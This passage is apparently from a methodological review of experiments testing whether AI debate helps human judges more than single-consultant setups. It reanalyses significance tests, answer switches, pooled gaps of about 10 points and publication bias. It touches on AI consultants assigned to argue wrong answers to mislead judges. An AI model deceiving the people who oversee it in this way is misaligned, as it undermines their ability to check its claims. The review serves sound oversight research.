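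The paper reports that debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, and concludes that the benefit is largest for mainstream judges. The two advantages differ by 10.4 points, with a standard error of 6.3 if sessions are independent. That gives p ≈ 0.10 and an interval from −2 to +23 points.

Some of the difference also arose because mainstream judges, by chance, met more dishonest consultants (119) than honest ones (108), while sceptics met almost equal numbers. Weighting honest and dishonest consultancies equally reduces the mainstream gap to 13.8 points, leaves the sceptics' gap at 4.7, and raises the p-value for the difference to 0.12.

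The paper's mixed-effects model of this interaction gives p = 0.13, which is probably too low because of the missing terms discussed earlier. Two other models, one for each protocol, compare the belief groups. The odds of a correct verdict were 0.70 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptics after consultancy (p = 0.11) and 1.10 times as high after debate (p = 0.66). The paper suggests from this that debate may equalise performance, but neither difference is significant. The team also chose the control variables for each model separately by stepwise selection, so the consultancy model adjusts for politics and the debate model for where people live. None of these three results tests the overall 10-point gap.

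The caption of the paper's first figure also gives two p-values that are too low. It gives p < 0.01 for the sceptics' gap of 4.7 points, while the text gives p = 0.2 and calls the gap non-significant. The text is right, since a simple test gives about 0.29. The caption also gives p < 0.01 for the fall in accuracy during consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. But the paper's table shows that 85 sessions ended with a switch away from the right answer and 79 with a switch towards it, and a difference that small has a p-value of about 0.6.

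#### Who gained from debate

Those switches are more informative than the belief groups. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover how often judges changed their answers.

| First verdict | Protocol | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Debate | 165 | 74 (45%) |
| Wrong | Consultancy | 173 | 79 (46%) |
| Right | Debate | 283 | 240 (85%) |
| Right | Consultancy | 275 | 190 (69%) |

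Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Its advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. The same pattern appeared in Carro and colleagues' data, but it deserved suspicion there because it was an exploratory finding. Here it appears with different judges, claims and AI models.

The difference of 16 points among sessions that began with the right answer would remain significant with a design effect of about 5. A direct test of whether debate's advantage differs between right and wrong first verdicts gives p ≈ 0.01 if sessions are independent, but a design effect of about 1.7 would make the result non-significant. The selection problem applies here too, because better judges in the debate sessions might also be harder to mislead. Even so, finding a pattern in a second dataset after someone has described it in a first is much better evidence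 than either p-value alone.

### The studies side by side

Each gap in this table is accuracy with debate, or with arguments for both answers, minus accuracy in the comparison condition. The intervals treat verdicts as independent, so most are too narrow.

| Study and comparison | Judges | Questions | Verdicts per judge | Gap in points | 95% interval | Clustering in the published test | Judgment |
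|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn against quotations only | 194 | 1,472 | About 46 | −2 to −3 | −5 to 0 | No test reported | Robust evidence against a large benefit |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns against quotations only | 16 | Not reported | Not reported | −3 and 0 | Not calculable | Judges | Undetermined |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate against consultancy | Up to 19 | About 107 in debates | About 13 | +10.5 | 0 to +21 | None in the main test | Fragile |
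| Khan and colleagues, static debate against consultancy | 21 | 47 | About 23 | About +11.5 | +5 to +18 | None mentioned | Robust to plausible clustering |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive debate against consultancy | 21 | 47 | About 23 | About +6.5 | 0 to +13 | None mentioned | Fragile |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate against consultancy | 51 and 68 | Up to 121 | About 13 | +10 | +4 to +16 | None mentioned | Robust to plausible clustering, open to selection bias |
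| Carro and colleagues, debate against consultancy, adjusted | 172 | 10 topics | 1 | +12 | −2 to +27 | No direct test reported | Undetermined |

The table has no column for registration because none of these papers is known to have been registered. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues was registered, but it doesn't fit the table because all its participants could question an AI model.

### Can the results be pooled?

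Averaging every row would be meaningless because the experiments measured different things. The 2022 experiments measured what arguments add to quotations for someone who can skim the text, while the others measured what a second expert adds for someone who can't. The true benefit could be 10 points in one comparison and zero in the other.

The four studies that compare debate with consultancy have more in common, since the consultant in each argues for the wrong answer about half the time. The gaps are 10.5, 10, 10.1 and 12 points, with both versions from Khan and colleagues combined. The average, weighted by precision, is about 10 points. The interval runs from 7 to 14 if verdicts are independent, and from about 6 to 15 with the allowances for clustering used above.

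These gaps are surprisingly close together. Even if the true gap were identical in all four studies, the estimates would agree this well in only about one set of studies in 200. Part of the agreement comes from choosing the adjusted estimate for Carro and colleagues, whose data also support gaps of 9 or 19 points. The rest is probably coincidence, so the agreement doesn't show that debate is worth 10 points everywhere.

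The true gap probably varies between settings. Khan and colleagues found that judges were less accurate after debates between weaker models, and that weaker consultants misled fewer people. Four studies are too few to estimate how much the gap varies. If true gaps had a standard deviation of 5 points between settings, the gap in a new setting could be anywhere from about −2 to +22 points.

The four studies are also not entirely separate. Michael et al. and Khan et al. took their questions from the same collection of science-fiction stories, and the 2023 paper shares authors with both Khan et al. and the COVID-19 study. If these teams overlooked the same problem when they set up consultancy, it would affect several gaps at once, and a pooled interval would not account for it.

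Practice is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of debate, because three studies that scheduled the protocols differently all found a gap of about 10 points. In the 2023 study, the debates began months before the consultancies, so if people get better with practice, the order would have reduced the gap. In the COVID-19 study, the consultancies came first, which would have enlarged it. Khan and colleagues ran both protocols at the same time.

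### What selective publication would do

A pooled average can be misleading if the published studies are a biased selection. Suppose the true gap were 5 points in every setting, and researchers published a comparison only if it significantly favoured debate. Three studies did report a significant gap. Published estimates from studies with the same standard errors would average about 13 points (2023), 7 points (Khan and colleagues) and 8 points (the COVID-19 study). The reported gaps of about 10 points aren't far from those averages. Selective publication could therefore make a 5-point benefit look twice as large.

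But that would require many unpublished studies. With a true gap of 5 points, researchers would have to run about 11 such studies to get three significant results, leaving eight unpublished. With no true gap, they would need about 120. Human debate studies take hundreds of hours of paid judging, and the few teams that can run them know each other. Eight abandoned studies of this size would be hard to hide, and more than a hundred would be impossible to hide.

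Researchers in this field have also published some of their failures, including both 2022 experiments and the abandoned project on computer code. Four studies are too few for the standard methods of detecting missing studies, which test for a shortage of small studies with small effects.

Selecting among outcomes and subgroups within a study takes less effort and is harder to rule out. Final accuracy is a natural outcome to report, so this selection probably had fairly little effect on the overall gaps in the table. It could have had much more effect on the belief-group results in the COVID-19 study. Khan and colleagues limited the problem by holding back 47 questions until they had settled on their models and prompts, which is one more reason to trust their gap more than the others.
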